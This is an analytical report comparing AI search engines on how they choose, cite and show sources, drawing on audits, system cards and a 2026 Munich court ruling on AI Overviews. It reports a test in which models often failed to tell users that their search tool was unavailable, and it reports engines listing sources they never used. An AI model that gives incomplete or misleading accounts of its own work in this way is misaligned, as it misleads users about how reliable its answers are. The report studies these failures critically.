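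Google has also replaced the model several times. AI Mode started with a version of Gemini 2.0, moved to Gemini 2.5 in May 2025 and offered Gemini 3 Pro as an option from that November, according to PPC Land. AI Overviews had moved to Gemini 3 by February 2026. Petrarca's description of the November 2026 documentation, "a customized version of its Gemini AI model", doesn't identify the generation now in use.

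Oumi measured AI Overviews before and after the move from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, the only one of these changes with such a measurement from outside Google. It found that accuracy rose, but so did the share of answers with unsupported claims. The comparison can't isolate the model's effect, because Google may also have changed its retrieval or its rules for showing overviews between October and February.

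## How Perplexity, ChatGPT search and Copilot choose and show sources

OpenAI's manuals explain in some detail when ChatGPT searches, what it reads and where it puts links. For Perplexity and Copilot, the evidence below comes mostly from outsiders who recorded which pages the engines cited, which doesn't explain why the engines chose those pages.

### ChatGPT search

ChatGPT may search on its own, but users can also select Search or ask it to redo an answer with web results. When developers build on OpenAI's models, the model decides by default whether to search, but developers can require a search. An older type of connection uses models that always search before they answer, according to OpenAI's *Web search*.

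The amount of text the model reads also depends on the settings. Developers can choose a low, medium or high amount of material from search results, but no level guarantees a particular length or number of sources. Only reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, can open a page or look for a term within it, while other models rely on the text the search tool passes to them. When searching, a model is limited to 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, even if it can otherwise handle more.

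OpenAI's tool puts citations in the text by default and records which characters of the answer each one covers. It cites only "the most relevant references", but developers can request the complete list of pages the model consulted. That list may also include live feeds of sports, weather and financial data. A share price from a feed may not appear on any page the reader can open, as with the temperatures in Google's AI Overviews.

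OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT search*, describes a Sources button that opens a list of references. The list now includes "other relevant links" as well as cited pages, so a page's presence there doesn't show that the model used it.

Some of the answer may come from the model's own knowledge rather than the web. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant*, a model announcement from March 2026, presents balancing the two as an improvement. The model can, for example, add background to a recent news story instead of only summarising the search results, but that background may have no source.

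Users have to do much of the checking themselves when a search finds little. OpenAI warns on its help page that results and citations "can be incomplete, outdated, or incorrect", and suggests opening the source or asking ChatGPT to search again with a specific source, date or location. This advice helps only if the user notices a problem, and ChatGPT never declined to answer in the Tow Center test.

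OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of a more extreme case, in which models were given a task that would normally need a search but the search tool was unavailable. OpenAI counted how often the final answer failed to mention this. At the highest effort setting, GPT-5.6 Sol left it out ten times as often as its successor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran the test without the instructions it normally gives its models to prevent such omissions, so the rates in ChatGPT may be lower. The test doesn't cover the more ordinary problem of a search that works but returns poor pages.

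### OpenAI's error rates

In 2025, OpenAI measured errors in answers to real ChatGPT conversations with web browsing switched on, and reported the results in the chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
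| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3 and gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o, so both newer models made fewer errors than the ones they replaced. The first row works out to about 34 incorrect claims per 100 responses, but only about five of those 100 responses contained a major one, so either most of the errors were minor or some responses contained several major ones.

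The measured error rate also depends on the choice of questions. With browsing, gpt-5-thinking had a hallucination rate of 0.7% to 1.0% on three public sets of questions, according to OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. If both charts count individual claims, the same model made errors at least four times as often in real conversations as on these questions.

OpenAI reported improvements for GPT-5.3 Instant instead of error rates. On questions in fields such as medicine, law and finance, hallucinations fell by 26.8% with web access and 19.7% without, according to VentureBeat's *GPT-5.3 Instant cuts hallucinations by 26.8%*. These are relative reductions, so the 26.8% could be a fall from 10% to about 7.3% or from 30% to about 22%. The two figures don't show whether the model was more accurate with web access than without it.

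OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives scores on an "internal hallucination benchmark" that are unlikely to be error rates for search answers. The benchmark probably measures false claims such as having access to a tool that the model doesn't have. OpenAI lists it under alignment, and the post also says that Astra is three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misstate its own capabilities, which matches the scores first published, 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed these scores within hours to 2% and 9.4%, and later changed them again.

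The system card includes a test of factual errors, based on conversations that ChatGPT users had flagged for them. Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol. OpenAI warns that these conversations are especially prone to errors, so although the test can be used to compare models, it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT is wrong in ordinary use.

None of these figures compares one model's error rate with and without search. Braintrust's test of news questions comes closer, and the models in that test were far more accurate with search.

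### What outside tests show about Perplexity and Copilot

Perplexity runs a search for almost every prompt. Zhang, He and Yao (2026), in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, analysed answers to 602 prompts and found that Perplexity ran a search for every prompt, ChatGPT for 98.6% and Google for 99.7%. Some of the prompts asked for sources, so ChatGPT may search less often in everyday use.

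The number of citations varies much more, both between engines and between tests. *Scoring With the Engine* (Tannenbaum, 2026) records the citations that four engines gave in June 2026 for 15 commercial prompts, all about software that tracks a company's visibility in AI search.

| Engine | Citations per prompt, Zhang, He and Yao | Citations per prompt, Tannenbaum |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 16.4 | 10.0 |
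| Google | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| ChatGPT | 6.9 | 17.8 |
| Copilot | – | 4.5 |

ChatGPT cited the fewest pages in the first test and the most in the second. The second test used only 15 prompts on one subject, so it is weak evidence about ordinary questions, but it shows that a product that cites few pages in one test can cite many in another.

The engines also cite different pages. In 84.9% of Tannenbaum's comparisons, two engines cited no URL in common for the same prompt. One page can have several URLs, which would hide some matches, but 60.3% of the pairs didn't share even a website. Some of the difference is chance, since an engine's own sources also change from day to day. For engines other than Google, only about a third of the pages an engine cited over two consecutive days were cited on both days. Still, the same engine's answers on consecutive days shared far more sources than two engines'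 answers on the same day.

Companies may also favour different kinds of site. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of conversations with AI models from early 2025 that can search, found that Perplexity's models tended to cite YouTube, social media and community sites, while OpenAI's favoured mainstream news.

Zhang, He and Yao also tried to measure how much each cited page contributed to the answer. Their score, from 0 to 1, is higher if the answer cites the page early, repeatedly and in many paragraphs, or if it shares much of the page's wording. Pages cited by ChatGPT averaged 0.27, while those cited by Google and Perplexity averaged about 0.06. Part of that gap may be due to the number of citations, because an answer with few sources has to cite each one more often. Similar wording also doesn't prove that the model took the text from that page. But Perplexity's low score fits the EBU study,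 in which Perplexity listed pages it hadn't used.

Copilot is the hardest of the three to describe. Microsoft's *Web search*, a manual for developers who use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud service, describes two modes. In the fast mode, the model sends the user's question to the search tool unchanged and bases its answer on the top-ranked sources. In the more thorough mode, a reasoning model manages the search itself. The manual covers a different product, so Copilot may use either approach or something else. Copilot declined to answer for more than half of the Tow Center's excerpts.

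### Pages that an engine visits but doesn't cite

*The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the pages that engines visited with the pages they cited. The researchers used about 14,000 responses from March and April 2025, collected by LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models. Each of about 7,000 questions went to two of 11 models from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google. The researchers counted a page as visited if it appeared in the response's search log, and as cited if the answer linked to it. They excluded citations that matched nothing in the log.

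| | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Sonar (Perplexity) | Gemini (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages visited (median) | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Pages cited (median) | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Pages visited but not cited (median) | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Responses with no visited pages | 24% | 2% | 34% |
| Responses with no citations | 25% | 11% | 92% |

To compare the companies on equal terms, Strauss and colleagues built a statistical model of a typical current-affairs question with five visited pages in the log. It multiplies the chance that an answer leaves at least one page uncited by the average number left uncited when that happens. The result is 0.18 uncited pages for GPT-4o, 3.04 for Gemini and 3.12 for Sonar. Sonar almost always leaves about three of the five pages uncited, while Gemini cites all five in 30% of cases and leaves out more than four, on average, in the rest. In practice Sonar leaves more than three pages uncited,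 because it usually visits ten.

OpenAI's tiny gap between pages visited and pages cited is probably misleading. Strauss and colleagues suspect that its logs listed mainly the pages the model later cited. About 7% of GPT-4o's citations weren't in the logs, and in a few trials the ChatGPT website showed far more visits than the logs did. Developers can now request the complete list of pages consulted, so a new study could measure the gap more reliably.

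The 92% for Gemini, by contrast, may overstate how often its answers lack citations. The researchers counted links in the text of the answer, but Google's developer service can supply citations separately for an app to display. In the EBU study, whose journalists used the Gemini app a few weeks later, 42% of responses had no link to a specific page, which is still a high share but less than half of 92%.

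Models from the same company also differed in how many extra citations they gave for each extra page they visited. Strauss and colleagues estimated 0.19 for one version of Sonar and 0.44 for another, which reasons before answering. The differences within companies were larger than those between them, which suggests that a company could credit more of its sources without changing to a different kind of technology.

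#### Why support scores miss these pages

Leaving out a visited page does the reader no harm if the page contributed nothing to the answer. Strauss and colleagues assume that every logged page was relevant, so their gap is an upper limit on how many of those pages shaped an answer without credit. But omitting a page that did shape the answer is a citation failure, even if every link in the answer supports its claim.

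Suppose an engine reads ten pages about the lighthouse at Marrow Head and takes the date of the electric lamp, 1934, from a careless travel blog. It then cites a tourist board page that copied the date from that blog. The cited page supports the sentence, so citation recall and precision are both perfect. The reader sees an apparently official source and has no reason to suspect the blog. If the blogger corrects the date, the engine's answer may change even though its cited source stays the same.

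If a model uses a page without citing it, citation recall catches the omission only if no cited page supports the claim. Recall and precision are both calculated from the answer and the pages it links to, so an uncited page can't affect either score. Wallat and colleagues studied the reverse faithfulness problem, looking for pages that the model cited but hadn't used.

Strauss and colleagues propose that companies give every retrieved page an identifier and a relevance score, and include both with the answer. Outsiders could then list the pages the model received and see which ones it left out. Finding out which pages affected the answer would still require an experiment, such as removing the blog, running the question several times and checking whether 1934 disappears.

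### The design choices compared

The table compares these three products with you.com's Answer API and Google's AI Overviews. A dash means the evidence in this report doesn't settle the point, though the company may have disclosed it elsewhere.

| Product | When it searches | Text it reads | Where citations appear | Time per answer | Option to decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT search | When current information would help, or on request | Search results; reasoning models can open pages | In the text, plus a Sources list | Several minutes for some long research | – |
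| Perplexity | For all 602 prompts in one test | – | In the text | – | Used for under 0.5% of questions in 2023 |
| Copilot | – | – | – | – | Used for most Tow Center excerpts |
| You.com Answer API | For each question | Passages copied word for word | In the text, with separate excerpts | – | Unclear what happens when a claim fails its check |
| Google AI Overviews | With each Google search | Extracts from top pages, according to a patent | Links, often to a highlighted passage | – | Shows no overview when confidence is low |

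A single row for ChatGPT in a comparison table can cover several systems. In August 2026, OpenAI gave free users a new default model and let Plus and Pro subscribers set the model's effort level, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). The version of GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary ChatGPT conversations also differs slightly from the one developers use, so an audit that reaches the model through the developer service may get different answers and citations from those a ChatGPT user sees.

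## Whether some engines are lastingly better, and why

In December 2024, you.com's co-founder Richard Socher criticized his competitors' citations in Fast Company's *Meet the founder behind the AI answer to search*. He said, without giving data, that in half of cases they were "random numbered links sprinkled behind" sentences generated by a large language model and had nothing to do with the text.

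*Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024), an audit from four months earlier, supports part of this. The team that later built DeepTRACE put 303 questions to you.com, Perplexity and Bing's chatbot and had a language model check the citations. More than half of Perplexity's citations led to a page that didn't support the sentence citing it, which is close to Socher's figure. But about a third of Bing's citations and about a third of you.com's own also failed the check.

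Socher's charge is also harsher than saying that a cited page doesn't support a claim. A page about the lighthouse at Marrow Head that omits the tower's height doesn't support a claim about the height, but the link to it isn't random. In the 2026 audit by Onweller and colleagues, most links led to a page on the right subject, though many of those pages didn't support the claim.

A customer choosing an engine needs to know more than how it did in one month. The claim that some engines are lastingly better has three premises:

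1. Engines differ in how good their answers and citations are.
2. The difference survives new versions of the products.
3. Something keeps it in place that competitors can't easily copy.

### The order changes with the task

The first premise is true, but no engine comes first in every test.

| Test | Measure | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, early 2023 | Citation precision | Bing Chat, Perplexity, NeevaAI, YouChat |
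| Same test | Citation recall | Perplexity, NeevaAI, Bing Chat, YouChat |
| *Search Engines in an AI Era*, August 2024 | Citation accuracy | You.com and Bing about level, Perplexity |
| Same test | Fewest unsupported statements | Bing, then you.com and Perplexity about level |
| EBU and BBC, May–June 2025 | Fewest significant sourcing issues | Copilot and Perplexity level, ChatGPT, Gemini |
| Same test | Fewest significant accuracy issues | All four within 4 points |
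| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, August 2025, deep research modes | Citation accuracy | GPT-5, you.com, Copilot, Perplexity, Gemini |
| Same test | Fewest unsupported statements | GPT-5, Gemini, you.com, Copilot, Perplexity |
| Suzgun and colleagues, February 2026 | Correct answers about same-day news | Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 |
| Same test | Correct answers to questions with a false detail | Grok 4, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 |
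| Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026 | Smallest share of AI-generated pages among those cited | ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini, Copilot |

Gemini ranked last for sourcing in mid-2025 and first for correct answers about the news in February 2026. GPT-5 ranked first in the deep research comparison but last among the leading models on questions with a false detail. Some of these reversals reflect new versions or different modes of the same product. The order can also change within a single test when researchers score the same answers on a second measure. In Liu and colleagues' 2023 test, Bing Chat ranked first on precision but third on recall.

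You.com is missing from most of these tests. The Tow Center, the EBU and BBC, Suzgun and colleagues, and Allaham and Diakopoulos all left it out, and the two large audits of 2026 covered only Google's AI Overviews. NewsGuard included you.com in January 2026 but reported one combined figure for 11 chatbots.

Only the DeepTRACE audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues gives separate results for you.com and a Google product, Gemini's deep research mode. You.com had the higher citation accuracy, while Gemini had fewer unsupported statements. On debate questions, 63.1% of you.com's reports were one-sided, compared with 80.1% of Gemini's.

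The paper's figures for uncited sources cast doubt on this comparison. Gemini's is 14.5%, which would mean that an average report cited about 28 of its 33 listed sources, but the same table implies only about five citations per report. The printed formula divides cited sources by listed ones, so 14.5% may be the share cited, or about five sources. That reading can't be right for GPT-5, whose figure is 0% although its reports were full of citations. Until someone resolves this inconsistency, the audit is weak evidence that you.com cites better than Gemini, and it provides no evidence about AI Overviews or AI Mode.

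### How long a lead lasts

To show that a lead lasts, researchers need at least two rounds with similar questions and similar grading. Few have done this.

The DeepTRACE team's 2024 and 2025 papers may not represent two separate rounds of data collection. For the ordinary search products, both papers give the same averages, including 18.8 statements per Perplexity answer and 4.0 sources per Bing answer. Two fresh collections a year apart would be unlikely to match so exactly, so at least some of the figures that the later paper dates to August 2025 were probably a year old.

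Between the 2023 and 2024 audits, you.com rose from last place for citation precision to about level with Bing. Its score hardly changed, from 64% to about two-thirds, while Bing and Perplexity scored much lower the second time. The 2024 audit used harder questions and an automatic judge, which could have lowered everyone's score. You.com's citations probably improved, since its score held steady on what seems to have been a tougher test. Either way, Perplexity's 2023 lead over you.com lasted less than 18 months.

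The best-supported lasting difference between engines is Gemini's trouble with sources, which appeared in four tests by three separate teams over eight months. Gemini had the most sourcing issues in both BBC rounds, in December 2024 and mid-2025, and was the only one of the four assistants that didn't improve between them. In February 2025 it gave only one fully correct answer to the Tow Center's 200 excerpts, and that August it had the lowest citation accuracy of the five deep research modes in DeepTRACE.

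By February 2026 the results had changed. Gemini 3 Flash linked to sources more often than any other model Suzgun and colleagues tested, although Gemini 3 Pro did so least often. Nobody has repeated the BBC's grading on the newer models, so it isn't clear whether the links also improved.

A new model can also make citations worse. Onweller and colleagues found that citation support was 23 points lower with Claude Opus 4.6 than with Claude Opus 4.5.

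#### How large a difference must be

Engines answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so some gaps between engines are due to chance. Sielinski, who works for a company that measures visibility in AI search, found that with samples of 200 queries, the margins of error usually overlapped when two websites' shares of citations differed by less than 5 to 7 percentage points. This is a cautious test, because two results can differ by more than chance would explain even if their margins overlap slightly. The study measured which websites an engine cites and did not directly measure whether those websites support the answer.

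Suppose a tester checks one citation per question, and about 60% of each engine's citations support the claims they are attached to. With 200 questions, two engines' support rates would have to differ by about 10 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. With 1,000 questions, they would have to differ by about 4 points. Checking several citations per answer lowers this threshold less than checking the same number of citations from different answers, because citations in the same answer tend to succeed or fail together.

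By this standard, the 48-point gap between Gemini and ChatGPT on sourcing in the EBU study is real. The gap of less than a point between Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 in February 2026 is too small to count, even with 2,100 questions. GPT-5's 7-point lead over you.com on citation accuracy in DeepTRACE is borderline.

A large sample taken on one day can still mislead if the engine changes afterwards. In Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, researchers sent 651 questions about home internet service to models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity every day for 90 days. They compared how often each engine cited different pages of the same website. Within a two-week period, about two-thirds of the variation between pages was repeatable. Between periods ten weeks apart, the shared part fell to 29% for Gemini, 14% for ChatGPT and nothing for Perplexity. (Perplexity's result rests on little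 data, because the version they tested cited no page in 96% of its answers.)

A change in the pages an engine cites doesn't prove that its support rate has changed, because the engine might have swapped one good page for another. But an engine audited last summer was citing largely different pages from those it cites now.

### What could keep a lead in place

The third premise requires a cause that affects one company more than its competitors and that they can't remove within a few months. Several popular explanations only explain why all the engines make citation errors.

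#### Time and money spent on each answer

If effort decides quality, slower and more expensive modes should cite better, and in a rough comparison across the DeepTRACE team's two papers, most did. GPT-5's citation accuracy was 79% in deep research mode and 31% with ordinary web search. You.com's was 72% in deep research and about two-thirds in ordinary search, and Perplexity's was 58% in deep research and less than half in ordinary search. Copilot's slower mode did no better than its ordinary one.

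Other tests found the opposite. In the Tow Center test, the paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more wrong answers than the free ones, and citation support fell steeply when Onweller and colleagues let models make more searches. Extra effort seems to help some systems and hurt others, depending on how well they keep track of their sources.

Money is also unlikely to give any engine a lasting advantage. In early 2023, an interviewer for VentureBeat suggested to Socher that an AI answer cost 10 to 100 times as much as an ordinary search. Socher put the extra cost at 50% to 70% "at most" for you.com and expected it to fall. Any competitor could afford to match you.com if he was right. The interviewer's higher estimate would mean that Google and Microsoft could outspend you.com and that the largest companies should have had the best citations, but Google's Gemini often had the worst in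 2025.

#### Different sources and blocked pages

Engines might also differ because they draw on different parts of the web. They certainly cite different pages. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the sources in Google's AI Overviews, its ordinary results and Gemini, using 11,500 queries sent to Google in December 2025. The average Jaccard similarity, which is the number of pages on both lists divided by the number on at least one, was 0.18 between the overviews and the ordinary results and 0.11 between the overviews and Gemini. If each list had ten pages, the overviews would share about three with the ordinary results and about two with Gemini.

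Other companies' engines cite websites that overlap less with Google's search results. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues asked 1,000 questions, such as which airlines had the best reviews this season, and compared the websites each engine cited with those in Google's top ten. The average overlap ranged from 15.2% for Perplexity to 4.0% for GPT-4o. For more than half of the questions, GPT-4o cited none of the websites in Google's top ten.

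Engines also vary in how many different websites they cite. In answers to the same 712 questions, Allaham and Diakopoulos counted 3,964 websites for ChatGPT and 1,750 for Perplexity. ChatGPT's citations were still the most concentrated of the four engines they tested, because it cited a small group of sites repeatedly.

The searches an engine writes and the way it ranks results also affect which sources it uses. Access to different parts of the web can't be the only reason engines differ, since Google's own products share so few sources. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT cited only pages its own search had retrieved, and that those pages rarely appeared in Google's or Bing's results. Among pages of the same website, whether the search retrieved a page explained 32% of the variation in citations, while page properties such as length and wording explained 2.8%.

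Better retrieval makes answers more accurate. Failed searches caused most of the errors in the news test by Suzgun and colleagues, and in Braintrust's test GPT-5.6 Terra scored almost 4 points higher with you.com's search than with OpenAI's. A company with a better index and ranking system could hold a lead for some time, because these take years to build. Google should benefit most, and Gemini came first in the 2026 news test, but it came last on sourcing in 2025 despite the same advantage. You.com and its competitors also sell their search to developers, so any developer can buy access to better search.

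An engine could have an advantage if its company had permission to read pages that block its competitors. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews were less likely to use websites that block Google's AI crawler, even though the overviews could still reach those pages. But Copilot did poorly in the Tow Center test although no publisher blocked it, and Claude answered most questions about BBC stories correctly without ever citing the BBC.

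#### Users who seldom open the links

A company has little reason to fix its citations if customers don't check them. *Search Engines in an AI Era* also observed people using the engines, and they clicked on an average of about one source per task with you.com, Perplexity or Copilot, compared with almost four with Google. They clicked on even fewer when a question matched their own opinion, 0.48 on average, compared with 1.72 when it challenged them.

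The comparison with Google exaggerates the problem somewhat. Someone using ordinary search results has to open a page to read more than a snippet, whereas an AI search engine already gives an answer. The AI engines also listed only about four sources each, so there was less to click on.

People seem to like seeing citations. For *Search Arena*, researchers at Berkeley let visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In about 12,000 votes collected from March to May 2025, answers with more citations tended to win. The researchers then had a language model check the citations in about 800 conversations. In their statistical model, irrelevant citations raised an answer's score nearly as much as citations that supported the claim (0.273 versus 0.285).

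These are correlations, and voters also preferred longer answers, which tend to have more citations, so their apparent preference for citations may partly reflect a preference for length. Still, if voters had been opening the links, answers with irrelevant citations should have received fewer votes.

If this explanation is right, companies will compete on the number of citations and neglect their quality. You.com has advertised that its ARI agent cites more than three times as many sources as OpenAI's, without saying how many support the text. In the EBU study, Perplexity listed pages it hadn't used. But three of the four assistants improved their sourcing between the two BBC rounds, so companies must have had some other reason to work on it, perhaps the bad publicity.

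Careless users would weaken the pressure on every company equally to cite accurately. This helps explain why citation errors persist across the industry, but it gives no engine a lasting lead. If anything, it makes a lead less valuable, because a company gains few customers by citing more accurately than its competitors.

#### Tests that don't grade citations

Companies improve what they measure, and most of the scores they publish cover only the accuracy of answers, not of citations. Examples include you.com's SimpleQA and DeepSearchQA results and the factual error rates that OpenAI reports. One would therefore expect engines to become similarly accurate while their citations remain uneven.

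The evidence fits fairly well with the idea that the choice of tests explains why accuracy and sourcing show different patterns. In the EBU study, the four assistants were about equally accurate, but their rates of significant sourcing issues differed widely. Oumi found that AI Overviews became more accurate between October 2025 and February 2026, while the share of correct answers with unsupported claims rose. Neither study shows that the choice of tests caused this pattern, and citations may just be harder to get right.

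The usual tests also cover a small part of what people ask. In *Search Arena*, 19.3% of the prompts were requests for a fact. Most of the others asked for things like analysis, recommendations or advice, and SimpleQA contains no such questions. A company that relied on user votes instead would run into the problem of irrelevant citations.

Like careless users, this affects all the companies. It would also be easy to change, since any of them could start grading citations at any time. The first to do so might gain an advantage, but competitors could do the same once they saw the scores.

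#### Google's advertising income

Socher's explanation for Google is its advertising revenue. He told VentureBeat in early 2023 that Google earned $150 billion a year from advertising on search pages. If an AI answer left room for one advertisement instead of six, he argued, Google would lose $500 million a day and have little reason to launch it. He added that people click on more advertisements when the ordinary results are less useful.

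The figures are inconsistent, because a loss of $500 million a day comes to about $183 billion a year, more than the entire income he was describing. The prediction also failed in its simple form. Google launched AI Overviews the following year, and Grossman and colleagues found that by December 2025 they appeared for 51.5% of a representative set of real searches.

The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that Google might show AI answers mainly where it has few advertisements to lose. Grossman and colleagues got an AI overview for 94.6% of requests for an explanation but for only 17.4% of searches taken from Amazon, such as "star lamp projector galaxy". The wording of the searches can't explain most of this gap, because turning ordinary questions into keywords lowered the share with an overview only from 86.2% to 76.5%.

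Google says it shows an overview when a summary would add something to the ordinary results, and a shopper who types the name of a product probably wants to see products. This explanation and the advertising one both predict fewer overviews on shopping searches, so the data can't separate them. Telling them apart would require comparing searches that are equally suited to a summary but bring in different amounts of advertising money.

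Advertising might also affect which pages Google cites. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews and Gemini used Google's own websites significantly more than ordinary search did. Visits to those sites can earn Google money, but a YouTube video may also be the best answer to a practical question.

None of this bears directly on accuracy. An incentive to show fewer overviews gives Google no reason to make them less accurate, and withholding the doubtful ones would raise their average accuracy. Socher was also promoting a competitor to Google when he made the argument.

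#### Liability in court

Fear of lawsuits could make companies more careful, and a German court gave Google reason to fear them in 2026. The case began in January, when Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to the name of a Munich publishing house. The AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and linked the publisher and one of its subsidiaries to fraudulent subscriptions and to disreputable companies they had no connection with. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that didn't mention either publisher.

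The publishers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't deal with complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar overview, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. The overview later changed to include a warning not to confuse the publisher with the disreputable company.

On 28 May, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, held Google directly liable for the overview. It found that the overview was Google's own statement because the AI had evaluated the search results and presented them in its own words and structure. Some of the claims appeared on none of the linked pages. European law shields companies that only host or link to other people's content, but the court ruled that this protection didn't apply. It banned Google from repeating most of the disputed claims.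 Each violation carries a fine of up to €250,000, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*.

Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a person who publishes a false statement is still liable even if readers could discover the mistake. It added that overviews would lose much of their value if everyone had to check every link. The judges also thought Google could compare an overview with the pages it was based on, as Xu and colleagues did automatically for more than 7,000 overviews.

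Stanciuc (2026), in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*, notes that the court's reasoning could extend to every AI answer engine. That reasoning may not survive, as Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that Google would appeal and that it said the vast majority of its overviews were accurate. On 1 June, a Berlin court took a different view in a trademark and unfair competition case. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), it found that users understand AI summaries as drawn from other websites, and it declined to treat the text as Google's own commercial communication. Both decisions could stand because the cases involved different areas of law.

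If liability improves quality, Google should now make fewer false claims about people and companies in Germany than before the ruling, or show fewer overviews about them. Nobody has published such a comparison. The audits that show Gemini behind its competitors came before the ruling, so the ruling can't explain their results.

The effect would be limited to errors that people would sue over, such as a false accusation of fraud against a publisher, and would not extend to errors like a wrong height for a lighthouse. Because every AI search engine writes its own text, the Munich reasoning would put similar pressure on all of them. It might push them towards Bing Chat's approach in 2023, when the engine stayed close to the wording of its sources and had the most precise citations but the least useful answers.
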